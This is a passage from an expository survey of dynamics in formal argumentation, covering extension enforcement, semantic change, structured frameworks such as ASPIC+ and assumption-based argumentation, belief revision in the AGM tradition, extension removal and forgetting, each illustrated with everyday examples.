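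A minority of problems can take much longer to solve than is typical. Doutre and Mailly, in *Semantic Change and Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation* (2017), ran Pakota on random frameworks of 50 to 300 arguments with a ten-minute limit. Strict enforcement under preferred semantics exceeded the limit so often that they left it out of their analysis. An agent in a live debate could use the solver for most of the other tasks but would need a fallback for this one, such as accepting a change that works even though a smaller one might exist.

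### Changing the standard of proof

An agent can sometimes get the result it wants by changing the semantics instead of the graph. Baumann and Brewka interpret this as a change in the standard of proof, and Baumann and colleagues compare it to the difference between criminal and civil law.

Doutre and Mailly give an example with seven arguments. Argument a₁ attacks a₂, which attacks a₃. Arguments a₃ and a₄ attack each other, and a₄ also attacks one member of a cycle of three. The only stable extension contains a₁, a₄ and one argument from the cycle. Under stable semantics, an agent who wants {a₁, a₃} to be an extension would have to change the graph, because accepting a₃ defeats a₄ and leaves the cycle unresolved. Preferred semantics allows undecided arguments, so {a₁, a₃} is already a preferred extension and the agent need not change any attacks.

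This approach is useful when a debate has closed and nobody may add or dispute anything. Doutre and Mailly also propose combining it with changes to the graph. The agent chooses the semantics that requires the fewest changes to attacks, and breaks ties by taking the one closest to its current semantics. To measure closeness, they link two semantics if every extension under one is always an extension under the other and no third semantics lies between them, then count the links. Stable semantics is one link from preferred semantics and two from complete semantics.

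Doutre and Mailly tested how much an agent could reduce the cost of strict enforcement by switching semantics, using 400 random problems of each size. For most problems with 50 arguments, the cost differed substantially between stable semantics and either complete semantics or admissibility. The proportion of problems with nearly equal costs rose with the size of the framework, but a significant number still showed a difference at 300 arguments. Doutre and Mailly counted a difference of more than about 10% in either direction as a success for semantic change, but an agent benefits only if it starts from the semantics with the higher cost. The success rate therefore overstates how often a given agent would gain by switching.

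Switching between Dung's four semantics cannot help an argument that belongs to no admissible set, because all four require an extension to be admissible. No admissible set in the wedding graph contains a, so the planner cannot get the garden accepted this way. Even where a switch would work, the other participants have to agree to it. For example, a litigant who is losing under the standard of proof chosen by the court cannot choose another.

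## Do the results about change still hold when arguments have internal structure?

Some results about change still hold when arguments have internal structure. When an agent builds its arguments from a knowledge base, new information changes the graph, so a result about every expansion also covers the expansions that new information can produce. For example, no expansion can make a reasoner accept two arguments together if one attacks the other. But other results, such as Baumann and Brewka's enforcement theorem, establish that a suitable expansion exists, and the agent may have no premise or rule that would produce it. Baumann's characteristic, the smallest number of changed attacks that enforces a set, becomes only a lower bound, because the smallest change to the graph may require arguments that no one could build.

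### What the nodes and arrows leave out

In *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics*, Prakken tested the enforcement theorem against ASPIC+. An ASPIC+ knowledge base contains *axioms* and ordinary premises, and only the ordinary premises can be attacked. An argument can attack another by contradicting an ordinary premise or the conclusion of a defeasible rule (one that admits exceptions), but not the conclusion of a strict rule. It can also *undercut* the other argument by showing that a defeasible rule does not apply in this case. An attack fails if the argument it targets is stronger, unless the attack is an undercut, which always succeeds.

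This structure limits how the graph can change:

- Nobody can attack an argument that uses only axioms and strict rules. In assumption-based argumentation, the same goes for an argument that uses no assumptions.
- Nobody can delete an undercutting attack while both arguments remain, since no preference cancels it.
- Deleting an argument also deletes every larger argument that contains it.
- Attacking an argument also attacks every larger argument that contains it.
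- Adding a premise adds every argument that the agent can now build with it.

Because of the last point, an agent can defeat its own purpose. Suppose the driver argues that the bridge will be quick because it usually is. A passenger replies that this rule does not apply on Fridays, because commuters normally fill the bridge. The driver could answer that today is a public holiday, so there are no commuters. But she also has a rule that the bridge's usual speed is not a reliable guide on public holidays, because of day-trippers. The premise that defeats the passenger's objection therefore also creates a new objection to her original argument. In an abstract framework, she could add the answer without the new objection. One of Prakken's formal examples has this pattern.

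### Two disputes in which enforcement fails

Rapberger and Ulbricht (2023), in *On Dynamics in Structured Argumentation Formalisms*, describe a couple planning their weekend. Jane wants to go to the cinema to see a film she has heard about. Antoine replies that he would rather not go if the tickets are too expensive. Jane answers that she has a voucher, so they can go for free. Antoine's argument attacks Jane's first argument, and her second attacks his, so Antoine loses.

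According to the enforcement theorem, Antoine can still win by adding an argument that attacks the voucher. But the voucher is a fact in this dispute and depends on no assumption, so nobody can build an argument that attacks it. Any admissible set containing Antoine's argument would have to attack the voucher, so no addition to the knowledge base can make his argument accepted. Prakken makes the same point with two arguments, one of which attacks the other and cannot itself be attacked.

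Enforcement can also fail when someone does have an answer to the attacker. The following dispute has the structure of another of Prakken's examples:

- A: the bridge is open. (The driver has simply assumed this.)
- B: the radio has warned of a storm, so there is probably a storm at the bridge, and the bridge always closes in a storm.
- C: the traffic camera shows an empty bridge, so the bridge is probably closed.
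- D: the radio has warned of a storm, so there is probably a storm at the bridge, and the camera's pictures prove nothing in a storm.

B and C attack A, which is too weak to attack them back, and D undercuts C. The driver accepts B and D and rejects A. A passenger wants her to accept A, and the only new argument anyone can offer is E: the weather station on the bridge has recorded calm air all day, so there is no storm.

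1. To defend A, the passenger must attack B. The radio warning is a fact and the rule about closing has no exceptions, so he can only attack the step from the warning to the storm.
2. E attacks that step. D contains the same step, so E attacks D as well.
3. With D defeated, nothing defeats C.
4. C still attacks A, so the driver still rejects A.

In an abstract framework, adding one argument that attacked only B would be enough, because D would still defeat C, so the characteristic of {A} is 1. But every real argument against B is also an argument against D. Dung called arguments like E *controversial* because E defends A by attacking B but also indirectly attacks A by defeating D.

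Prakken lists further ways for enforcement to fail. An argument may have two attackers whose only available answers contradict each other. An old argument may defeat the only available answer. Preferences can also make enforcement fail, because ranking one argument above another to settle one conflict may, by transitivity, settle a different conflict the wrong way.

### Limiting expansions to arguments that someone could build

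Prakken's repair begins with a *universal argumentation framework*, which contains every argument that could come up and every possible attack between them. The agent's current framework is part of the universal one, but it may lack some of the attacks between its own arguments because the agent's preferences may cancel them. Any arguments that an expansion adds must come from the universal framework, and a designer can specify which expansions are *allowed*.

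In ASPIC+, an expansion is allowed only if the new graph corresponds to an enlarged knowledge base. The agent keeps its old premises, rules and preferences, and may add others from a fixed set. The new graph must contain every argument that the enlarged knowledge base supports and every attack that succeeds under its preferences. In the storm dispute, any allowed expansion that contains E's attack on B also contains E's attack on D. A designer may also disallow expansions for other reasons, such as a court's rules on evidence.

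The contents of the universal framework depend on the application. In a medical or criminal investigation, the general knowledge may be fixed, and only the observations an investigator might gather vary. In an online debate, people may offer almost any premise or rule.

Prakken then gives conditions under which enforcement works. Let S be a conflict-free set of arguments, none of which belongs to any extension. Under preferred and complete semantics, an allowed expansion can make S part of an extension if there is a set S′ of new arguments that meets two conditions once the agent has added their premises and rules:

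1. No member of S ∪ S′ attacks another member.
2. S ∪ S′ attacks every argument that attacks it.

The storm dispute fails the second condition when S = {A} and S′ = {E}, because C attacks A and neither A nor E attacks C.

An old argument outside S may supply part of the defence, so these conditions are not necessary, although Prakken states that they are both necessary and sufficient. Suppose D had instead been the argument that mud covers the camera's lens. E would no longer attack D, and the driver would accept A once she heard E. The second condition would still fail, because only D attacks C, and D is in neither S nor S′.

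A stricter condition guarantees sceptical acceptance under grounded, complete and preferred semantics. Nothing may attack S′, and S′ must attack every attacker of S. Prakken also covers debates in which participants may assert any statement as an indisputable fact. In these debates, an allowed expansion can make a single argument sceptically accepted unless it has an attacker that participants cannot attack without also attacking the argument itself. The passenger could win such a debate by asserting that there is no storm and that the camera is broken.

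Prakken admits that the general conditions are "quite high-level". They nearly restate the definition of an admissible set, so most of the effort goes into specifying the universal framework. This is a serious drawback for an agent in a changing environment, because someone has to list in advance the kinds of information that might arrive. Such a list can also be used to measure an argument's strength. Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, does this by counting the ways in which opponents could successfully attack the argument in allowed expansions. This measure fits the habit of decision-makers who give as few reasons as possible to reduce the chance of a successful appeal.

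### Why enforcement becomes hard to compute

In an abstract framework, an agent can tell whether some expansion enforces a set by checking the set for internal attacks. Rapberger and Ulbricht studied the same question in assumption-based argumentation. The agent wants a particular conclusion accepted and may add assumptions and rules, but no rule that directly derives that conclusion, since that would make the task trivial. No rule may derive an assumption either, as is common in this kind of argumentation. They proved that deciding whether the agent can succeed is NP-hard under all four of Dung's semantics.

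Enforcement is harder with a knowledge base because the agent can answer an objection only by attacking the assumptions behind it. Suppose a host wants her guests to accept a plan for dinner. Each guest objects unless the host grants at least one of that guest's wishes, and some wishes exclude each other, such as open windows and shut windows. In an abstract framework, the host can add one argument that attacks every objection, but with a knowledge base she has to find a combination of wishes that satisfies everyone. Rapberger and Ulbricht's proof turns any logical formula into a dispute of this kind, so a fast method for enforcement would also solve the formulas quickly.

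Strong equivalence also becomes hard to decide. Oikarinen and Woltran's test for abstract frameworks only compares two kernels, but Rapberger and Ulbricht proved that the problem is coNP-hard for assumption-based knowledge bases. If two abstract frameworks differ, some addition almost always gives them different extensions. The rules of a knowledge base restrict what an addition can do, so finding one that gives two knowledge bases different extensions may require a long search.

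An agent cannot avoid this search by comparing the graphs, because new information may affect two knowledge bases differently even if they have the same graph. Suppose Antoine tells Jane that he would rather not go to the cinema if he dislikes the trailer, and assumes that he will dislike it. Now suppose he only tells her that he would rather not go. The graph is the same in both cases. If he then watches the trailer and likes it, his objection fails in the first case but still stands in the second.

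*On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation* shows that logic programs can also be strongly equivalent when their graphs are not. In a story that illustrates the cause, a detective has two suspects, only one of whom can be the murderer. Both have an alibi, which the program records as a fact. The detective then learns that the witness behind the alibi was drunk. In the graph, this adds an argument that attacks the alibi, which results in two stable extensions, one for each suspect. In the program, the detective adds the rule "the alibi holds unless the witness was drunk", but the original fact remains and still clears both suspects. Because later rules can never remove that fact, two programs can be strongly equivalent even if they differ in ways that matter only when the alibi fails.

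The paper solves this by changing what it means to update a program. Under *rule refinement*, the new condition becomes part of the old rule, so the plain fact turns into "the alibi holds unless the witness was drunk". Two programs are then strongly equivalent exactly when their graphs are strongly equivalent under stable semantics, provided that the programs' rules contain only "unless" conditions and each conclusion has at most one rule. Whether refinement is appropriate depends on what the programmer meant by a fact. It suits an alibi that nobody has questioned yet, but not a voucher that Jane has in her hand, because it would let Antoine argue the voucher away.

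### When enforcement is fast again

Rapberger and Ulbricht label each argument in the graph with its conclusion and its *vulnerabilities*, the statements that would defeat it. One argument attacks another exactly when its conclusion is one of the other's vulnerabilities. Antoine's objection about the trailer has the vulnerability "Antoine likes the trailer", while his unconditional objection has none, so the graph now distinguishes them.

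With these labels, an agent can quickly test whether it can enforce an argument x under complete, preferred or stable semantics. It can enforce x unless x shares every vulnerability of one of its attackers, because anything that defeats that attacker also defeats x. Otherwise, for each attacker that x does not attack back, the agent can add a fact that exploits a vulnerability x does not share. (Stable semantics may require further facts to break odd cycles.) Jane can therefore overcome the objection about the trailer but not the unconditional one.

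The cost of enforcement in these labelled graphs depends on the target:

| Target | Complete, preferred, stable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| One argument | fast | fast |
| One conclusion | fast | fast |
| A set of arguments | fast | NP-hard |
| A set of conclusions | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Enforcing a set of conclusions is harder because several arguments may support each conclusion, and the agent has to find a combination of arguments that it can defend together. If new arguments are also not allowed to have certain conclusions, enforcing a set of arguments or a set of conclusions is NP-hard under all four semantics.

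The fast results for a single argument or conclusion carry over to assumption-based knowledge bases that meet two requirements. They must be *atomic*, meaning that every condition of every rule is an assumption, so no rule builds on the conclusion of another. This keeps the graph small, with one argument for each rule and each assumption. They must also have *separated contraries*, meaning that no assumption is the contrary of another. Otherwise, some assumptions would be immune to new rules, because any rule attacking them would have to conclude an assumption. The hardness proof uses immune assumptions to stop the agent from granting two incompatible wishes. Rapberger and Ulbricht found that strong equivalence is also tractable for knowledge bases that meet both requirements.

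Any assumption-based knowledge base can be converted to this form without changing what it currently supports, though the number of rules may grow exponentially. But the conversion can change how the knowledge base responds to new information. Suppose an agent assumes that a radio warning is correct, and has one rule that there is a storm if the warning is correct and another that the ferry stops if there is a storm. The conversion replaces the ferry rule with one that the ferry stops if the warning is correct. If the agent later sees a storm and adds that fact, it can use the original rules to conclude that the ferry has stopped, whether or not the warning was correct. With the converted rules, it can conclude this only by assuming that the warning was correct. The fast methods are therefore safest for an agent whose rules had this form from the start.

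Prakken points out that the test for a single argument also relies on a hidden assumption, namely that the agent can always find an indisputable argument that exploits a given vulnerability. Suppose Jane's only evidence that Antoine will like the trailer is a critic's praise, and both know that the film studio paid the critic. The test indicates that Jane can win, but her only argument fails.

### Adding structure to abstract frameworks

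*Structural Constraints for Dynamic Operators in Abstract Argumentation* (Wallner, 2020) keeps the abstract methods for changing frameworks and adds constraints on the graphs they may produce. One constraint might require any graph that contains an argument to also contain all of that argument's parts. Others might require anything that attacks a part to attack the whole argument too, or forbid attacks on Jane's voucher.

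Wallner states the constraints for *abstract dialectical frameworks*, a generalisation of Dung's frameworks in which each argument has an acceptance condition, a logical formula about the arguments linked to it. An argument can therefore depend on support from others as well as on the defeat of its attackers. Many of the constraints are quick to check, including those on which arguments and links are present. Some constraints on acceptance conditions are NP-complete or coNP-complete to check, but checking these is also quick if there is a fixed limit on how many arguments can link to each one. Wallner argues that adding constraints that are quick to check does not raise the complexity of enforcement, because enforcement is often NP-hard already.

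To test the approach, Wallner built a program that enforces verdicts by adding only supporting links, and ran it on 1,800 problems with a limit of ten minutes each. It found a best solution for 766, showed that 664 had no solution, and ran out of time on seven. The other 363 ended in errors, which Wallner suspects came from very large truth tables. Of these errors, 339 were in the 600 problems derived from assumption-based argumentation, the only one of the three problem groups that came from structured arguments. The experiment also left out constraints about the parts of arguments, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would handle them.

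Prakken's allowed expansions follow automatically from the knowledge base, whereas Wallner's method requires someone to write the constraints or a program to derive them. But a designer can use Wallner's method without specifying a universal framework, and can impose constraints unrelated to how arguments are built. Prakken notes that Wallner has also applied the method to assumption-based argumentation, requiring the graph to contain every argument the knowledge base implies.

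Liao (2026) makes a smaller addition to Dung's framework in *Abstract Argumentation with Subargument Relations*. A second kind of arrow records which arguments are parts of others, and the attack arrows show only direct attacks. To accept an argument, a reasoner must be able to defend all its parts. Suppose a walker argues that the tide tables are for this year, and uses this as part of a larger argument that the causeway will be dry at noon. If a friend objects that the tables are last year's, the walker rejects both arguments. In an ordinary framework, an agent that added only the friend's attack on the smaller argument would still accept that the causeway will be dry.

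Liao proved that the new arrows do not change the extensions of a fixed framework, provided that the ordinary graph already includes an attack on the whole argument for every attack on a part. The arrows make a difference when the framework changes. If the friend's objection attacks both of the walker's arguments, an ordinary graph does not show whether it attacks the larger one only because it attacks the smaller one. If so, withdrawing the attack on the smaller argument should leave neither argument under attack. If the friend also had a separate objection to the conclusion about the causeway, the larger argument would remain under attack.

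The new arrows require little extra information, since a program that builds arguments from rules already has a record of their parts, but Liao leaves the amount of computation and the study of updates to future work. The arrows capture only one kind of structure. They would ensure that an attack on the step from the warning to the storm defeats both B and D in the storm dispute, but Antoine could still add an attack on Jane's voucher in the cinema dispute.

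## How should a framework be revised when it conflicts with new information?

An agent sometimes learns from a source it trusts that it should stop accepting an argument, without hearing any counter-argument. Suppose a town council accepts three arguments, none of which attacks another:

- a: build a library, because the school has none.
- b: build a swimming pool, because the nearest one is an hour away.
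- c: repair the town hall, because its roof leaks.

The auditor then reports that a grant will pay for either the library or the pool, but not both. This conflicts with the accepted set {a, b, c}, so the council has to change its framework. Accepting only the argument for the library would fit the report, but it would also drop the argument for repairing the roof, which the report gives no reason to reject. The theory of belief change is an attempt to specify which changes are reasonable.

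### The AGM theory

The standard theory dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give it the name AGM. An agent may accept a statement, reject it, or leave it undetermined. In *expansion*, the agent makes up its mind about an undetermined statement. In *contraction*, it stops accepting or rejecting a statement and leaves it undetermined. In *revision*, it goes from rejecting a statement to accepting it, or the reverse. (AGM expansion adds a belief, whereas the expansions of a framework add arguments or attacks.)

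Diller, Haret and colleagues (2019), in *An Extension-Based Approach to Belief Revision in Abstract Argumentation*, work with six postulates for revision that Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon derived from AGM's:

1. After the revision, the agent believes the new information.
2. If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds it.
3. If the new information is consistent in itself, so are the revised beliefs.
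4. The result does not depend on how anyone words the old beliefs or the new information.
5. If the agent learns more, any possibility it already considered most plausible stays among the most plausible, unless the further information rules it out.
6. No other possibility joins them, unless the further information rules out all of them.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies all six postulates exactly when it works from a plausibility ranking. Situations that fit the agent's current beliefs come first, and the agent moves to the highest-ranked situations that fit the new information. Dalal's operator, a common choice, ranks situations by *Hamming distance*, the number of facts on which two situations differ. For sets of arguments, this is the number of arguments in one set but not the other, so {a, b, c} is at distance 1 from {a, c} and 2 from {c}.

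### Revision or update?

Katsuno and Mendelzon also distinguished revision, which corrects beliefs about an unchanged world, from update, which adjusts them because the world has changed. Suppose a driver knows that exactly one of a bridge's two lanes is open, but not which. If a reliable witness tells her that the left lane has been open all day, she can conclude that the right lane is closed. If she hears instead that workers have just opened the left lane, she can't conclude this, because the right lane may have been open before and may still be.

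Suppose an agent believes that only one of two lanes is open, but doesn't know which, and then learns that the left lane is open. In revision, she compares all the possibilities in which the left lane is open and keeps those closest to what she believed. In an update, she takes each possibility she considered before and works out how the change would have affected it. If the left lane was already open, nothing changes. If the right lane was open, both are open now.

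A changed environment therefore calls for update, as in ODeLP, where a new observation replaces its negation. But an agent often cannot tell whether it needs update or revision. If a camera shows traffic on a bridge that was reported closed, the bridge may have reopened or the report may have been wrong. Most operators defined for argumentation frameworks are revision operators, and an agent that uses one after a real change can make the driver's mistake about the right lane. One exception is YALLA, a logical language for describing updates to frameworks, which Diller and colleagues say goes well beyond their own work.

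An agent can apply revision to its accepted sets, its attack graph or its knowledge base.

### Revising the accepted sets

Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues (2014), in *On the Revision of Argumentation Systems*, consider the acceptance of arguments more fundamental than the attacks, so their operator first chooses the new accepted sets and only then looks for a graph. The council would proceed as follows:

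1. It lists the sets that fit the auditor's report, which are {a}, {b}, {a, c} and {b, c}.
2. It keeps those closest to {a, b, c}. These are {a, c} and {b, c}, each at distance 1.
3. It looks for frameworks with the same three arguments whose extensions, taken together, are exactly these two sets.

The third step has more than one solution. The council could keep two frameworks, one in which a attacks b and another in which b attacks a, each differing from the original by one attack. Or it could keep a single framework in which a and b attack each other, which differs by two attacks. Coste-Marquis and colleagues define one operator that minimises the changes to attacks first, and another that minimises the number of frameworks first.

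Sometimes no single framework can represent the result of a revision. Suppose a firm has decided to hire Ana and either Ben or Carla, so its extensions are {Ana, Ben} and {Ana, Carla}. It then learns that Ben and Carla will each join only if the other does. The sets closest to the original extensions that meet this condition are {Ana} and {Ana, Ben, Carla}. No framework has both as stable or preferred extensions, because under these semantics one extension never contains another. The firm has no reason to prefer either set, so Coste-Marquis and colleagues return two frameworks, one for each set.

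The operator adds no new arguments. Coste-Marquis and colleagues defend this with the example of a long public debate about taxation, in which experts have already made every argument anyone can think of. A politician can still try to change people's minds about which arguments defeat which.

Even changes to the same number of attacks can differ in how many verdicts they alter. In one of their examples, the only extension is {b, d, e} and the agent has to reject e. Two different changes to a single attack achieve this, but one gives {b, d} and the other gives {b, c, d}, which also brings in c for no reason connected with the new information. The agent can also set a price for each kind of change in an argument's label. If going from "in" to "out" is cheap, it will tend to defeat the arguments it gives up, and if going from "in" to "undecided" is cheap, it will leave them open. (Their illustration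 uses stable semantics, which leaves no argument undecided, so the second option needs a different semantics.)

If an agent keeps several frameworks after a revision, their number can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. Reasoning from the result can also become harder. Under grounded semantics, deciding whether a formula about acceptance holds after the revision is coNP-hard, even for formulas that are quick to check in an ordinary framework.

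### Revising the attack graph

New information may also concern the attacks themselves. Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues, in *A Translation-based Approach for Revision of Argumentation Frameworks*, handle this by translating the framework into propositional logic, for which revision operators already exist:

1. The agent writes a formula with one variable for each possible attack and one for each argument's sceptical acceptance. The formula lists which attacks are present and absent, and includes a general theory of how the attacks determine acceptance under the chosen semantics.
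2. It adds the same theory to the new information. Otherwise it could end up believing that it accepts both x and y although x attacks y, which no framework allows.
3. It revises the first formula by the second with an ordinary operator such as Dalal's.
4. It reads the attacks off each solution, which gives the revised frameworks.

The agent decides what to preserve by weighting the variables. With n arguments there are n² possible attacks, so if each change of status has weight n² + 1 and each change of attack has weight 1, changing every attack adds less total weight than changing one status. To protect the attacks instead, the agent can give each change of attack weight n + 1 and each change of status weight 1.

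One of their examples fits the following story. Organisers are choosing between a park and a hall for a concert, and the two options attack each other. A forecast of rain attacks the park, and the hall attacks the argument that its caretaker can have the evening off. The organisers accept the forecast and the hall. They then learn that the park has a covered stage, so the forecast is right but no longer counts against the park.

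If preserving attacks has priority, the organisers delete only the forecast's attack on the park. The park and the hall are then equally defensible, and the organisers sceptically accept only the forecast. If preserving statuses has priority, they also change a second attack, for instance by deleting the park's attack on the hall, so that they can still accept the hall. But a covered stage is no reason to think that the park has become a weaker alternative to the hall, so this second change preserves a conclusion that has lost its support.

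Coste-Marquis and colleagues let the agent add integrity constraints, which can protect particular attacks or forbid arguments from attacking themselves. The agent can also add new arguments, provided it lists them beforehand.

### Revising the knowledge base

If an agent builds its arguments from rules, it can revise the rules. Simari and several colleagues introduced *argument theory change* for DeLP in 2008. The new information is an argument, and the operator changes the program until that argument is undefeated:

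1. Add the rules of the new argument to the program.
2. Build the tree of defeaters with the new argument at its root.
3. If the root is defeated, find the branches responsible.
4. In each of these branches, choose an argument against the root and delete one of its defeasible rules, so that the program can no longer build it.
5. Check that the deletions have not also removed arguments that the root depends on.

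The agent believes that Simba, the sick lion cub, does not climb trees. A keeper then argues that Simba does, because Simba is in the zoo's exercise programme and animals in the programme climb trees. This argument is defeated by two others, one based on the rule that sick animals do not climb trees and the other on the rule that lions do not. The sickness argument has no permitted answer. The cub argument answers the lion argument, but is itself defeated by the sickness argument. Deleting the lion rule would therefore leave the keeper's argument defeated by the sickness argument. Deleting the sickness rule would remove that argument and let the cub argument defeat the lion argument, so the agent would believe that Simba climbs trees.

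The operator selects the least damaging deletion, but any deletion affects other cases. The agent can no longer argue that a sick leopard will stay on the ground, although the keeper said nothing about leopards. An exception for animals in the exercise programme would have made the rule longer but changed less in practice. Snaith and Reed (2016) study the corresponding problem for ASPIC+ in *Argument Revision*.

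### When no single framework fits

Suppose the auditor's report had been that the town can afford any two of its three projects, but not all three. The closest sets to {a, b, c} are now {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. A collection of sets is *realizable* under a semantics if some single framework has exactly those sets as its extensions, and this collection is not realizable under stable semantics:

1. Each pair of arguments belongs to an extension, so no argument in a pair attacks the other.
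2. For {a, b} to be stable, a or b must attack c.
3. By the first step, neither does.

Adding arguments would not help, because {a, b} would still have to attack c. Preferred semantics fails too. If {a, b} and {a, c} both defend their members, so does {a, b, c}. Since {a, b, c} also has no internal attacks, it is admissible, so {a, b} is not a maximal admissible set.

A collection of sets passes the general test for stable semantics if no set in it contains another and the collection is *tight*. In a tight collection, whenever adding an argument x to one of the sets gives a set outside the collection, the original set has a member that never appears with x in any set of the collection. The three pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} are not tight, because adding c to {a, b} gives a set outside the collection, but c appears with a in one pair and with b in another.

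Diller and colleagues want revision to produce a single framework, mainly because new information keeps arriving and an agent that ends its first revision with a set of frameworks cannot apply the same operator again. They therefore restrict the plausibility ranking so that, for every possible piece of new information, the top-ranked sets that fit it form a realizable collection. They prove that the operators satisfying the six postulates are exactly those that work from such rankings.

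Dalal's ranking breaks this restriction, as the council's case shows, but an agent can repair the ranking by breaking ties. Diller and colleagues put the arguments in a fixed order, such as alphabetical. Among sets at the same distance, the agent ranks smaller ones first. It then ranks sets of the same size by comparing all but the last argument of each. Here {a, b} and {a, c} both begin with a, and {b, c} begins with b, so the council keeps the first two. A framework in which b and c attack each other and nothing attacks a has exactly these two sets as its extensions. The method always works because sets that remain tied differ only in their last argument, so the agent can leave the shared arguments unattacked and make the last ones attack one another.

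The council now has a single framework, but the library is certain to go ahead only because its label comes first in the alphabet. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed to show that suitable rankings exist, and they leave the search for realistic ones to others. If the council cared most about the library, it could deliberately rank it first. If it had no such preference, the set of three frameworks would describe its position better.

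For complete semantics, no ranking solves this problem. If p and q attack each other, the complete extensions are ∅, {p} and {q}. Suppose the agent learns that it should accept at least one of them. By the second postulate, the revised framework must have exactly {p} and {q} as its complete extensions. No framework does, because every framework has a smallest complete extension contained in all the others, and neither {p} nor {q} contains the other.

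Revision is easier when the new information is itself a framework. Diller and colleagues describe someone who expects a higher minimum wage to raise unemployment and also accepts either that employers will move abroad or that they will invest in technology. This person then reads a trusted economist, whose framework has two extensions. In one, employers move abroad, more people look for work and unemployment rises. In the other, employers move abroad and invest in technology, and more people look for work. The first differs from the person's old views by one argument and the second by three, so the person adopts the first.

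In this kind of revision, the result is always a selection from the economist's extensions. Under stable and preferred semantics, every non-empty selection from a framework's extensions is realizable, so Dalal's operator works unchanged. But no framework has both {a} and {a, c} as extensions, so an agent could prefer {a} to {b, c}, {b, c} to {a, c}, {a, c} to {b}, and {b} to {a} without violating any of the six postulates. Diller and colleagues add a seventh postulate to rule out such cycles.

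They also analyzed this operator's computational complexity. Under stable semantics, the agent can find the smallest distance by binary search, so the number of NP-complete problems it has to solve grows logarithmically with the number of arguments. Under preferred semantics, the number of problems grows at the same rate, but each is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

Realizability is also an obstacle to update. Suppose p and q attack each other, and the world changes so that p becomes acceptable regardless of which other arguments are acceptable. Making the smallest change to each extension separately leaves {p} as it is and turns {q} into {p, q}. No single framework has both {p} and {p, q} as stable or preferred extensions. Methods that must produce a single framework therefore cannot always perform the update that a changed environment requires.

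### Dung logics

Two frameworks with the same extensions may have different extensions after the same additions, so a revision operator based only on extensions ignores differences that could soon matter. Baumann and Brewka's *AGM Meets Abstract Argumentation* (2015) therefore defines revision using *Dung logics*, a family of logics that preserve these differences.

In a Dung logic, the models of a framework are all the frameworks whose kernel contains the original framework's kernel. A kernel is the graph that remains after removing redundant attacks. Two frameworks have the same models exactly when they are strongly equivalent. The logic is monotonic, because adding to the kernel can only remove models. AGM expansion keeps the models that the old and new frameworks share.

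Revision is for cases in which the old framework and the new information share no models. One example has the arguments a, b and c under stable semantics, whose kernel omits any attack that a self-attacking argument makes on another argument. In the old framework, a attacks only itself, and the new information is that a attacks b. No model can satisfy both, because the attack on b would disappear from the kernel if a also attacked itself.

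Dalal's method would now choose the models of the new information closest to those of the old framework. Turning a model of the new information into a model of the old framework requires adding a's attack on itself and deleting all of a's other attacks, so the closest models are those in which a attacks only b. But no framework has exactly these models, because any framework that requires a to attack b also has models in which a attacks c. The only way to exclude those models is to make a attack itself, which would also exclude the attack on b.

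Baumann and Brewka showed that distance-based methods fail for this kind of reason, and constructed another operator that satisfies all the postulates for one Dung logic. According to Diller and colleagues, that logic is the one for stable semantics, and the operator works directly on the attacks and returns a single framework.

Baumann and Linker (2019) turned to contraction in *AGM Meets Abstract Argumentation*, a companion paper with the same main title. AGM's *recovery* postulate is a particular difficulty. It requires that an agent who gives up a belief and then adds it back regain everything it believed before. Suppose a attacks b and the agent gives up the information that a exists. It must then also give up the attack, since an attack needs both its arguments. Adding a back does not restore the attack.

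### Removing an extension

An agent may want to give up an entire extension instead of a single belief. Suppose a couple planning a trip will travel by plane or train, stay in a hotel or a hostel, and eat in restaurants or have picnics. The two options in each pair attack each other, which gives eight stable extensions. The couple then find that the plane, the hotel and restaurants together would exceed their budget, although they can afford any two of them.

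Baumann and Brewka (2019), in *Extension Removal in Abstract Argumentation*, adapted the AGM postulates for contraction to the removal of extensions. The result must be a framework, have no new extensions, and keep every old extension that the agent did not ask to remove. They proved that any two operators that satisfy the postulates give the same extensions, though their graphs may differ, whereas AGM contraction usually leaves several reasonable answers. They also point out that, oddly for a form of contraction, removing an extension can increase what a sceptical agent believes, because an argument then has to belong to fewer extensions to be accepted.

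The couple cannot remove the expensive trip by adding an attack from the plane to the hotel, because this would also exclude the affordable trip with a plane, a hotel and picnics. Deleting an attack does not work either, because each argument has only one attacker, and an argument that lost its attacker would belong to every extension. Diller and colleagues use a case with this structure to show that no framework with only the six original arguments has the required seven extensions.

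The solution is to add an argument s that attacks itself, and to make the train, the hostel and picnics each attack it. A stable extension cannot contain s, so it must attack s. The seven affordable trips each include at least one of these cheaper options, so they attack s and remain stable, while the expensive trip includes none and is no longer stable. One could read s as an objection to the trip's cost, which is met by choosing any of the cheaper options.

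Baumann and Brewka proved that this works in general under stable semantics. The agent keeps the original framework and adds one self-attacking argument for each extension it wants to remove. Every original argument outside that extension attacks the new argument. Under preferred semantics, s would make no difference because it attacks no other argument, so the agent needs a more complicated construction. Preferred and grounded semantics always give at least one extension, so an agent that uses either cannot remove every extension.

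### Forgetting an argument

An agent may also need to forget an argument, for example to focus on what matters for a decision. Simply deleting it from the graph can have unwanted effects. In the driver's chain d → c → b → a, she accepts b, the report that the bridge is closed, and rejects a. If her program deletes b, nothing attacks a any more, so she accepts a and drives to the closed bridge.

Baumann, Berthold and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting in Abstract Argumentation*, analyse a graph with this shape. Removing b from the accepted set {b, d} without changing the rest should leave {d}. They obtain this result by deleting b and adding an attack from d to a. The driver still rejects a, but the new attack is the wrong reason for doing so, because a faulty camera is not an argument against taking the bridge.

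The right result depends on why the agent is forgetting. In another example, a host will serve salmon or a cheese pie with wine or orange juice. White wine goes only with the salmon and red wine only with the pie, so there are four menus. One guest is pregnant and will ignore the wine, so the host can cross it out, which leaves salmon alone, salmon with juice, pie alone, and pie with juice. Another guest will not come if there is any alcohol, so the host has to discard both menus that include wine. The second result is realizable under stable semantics, but the first is not, because the menu with salmon alone is a subset of the one with salmon and juice.

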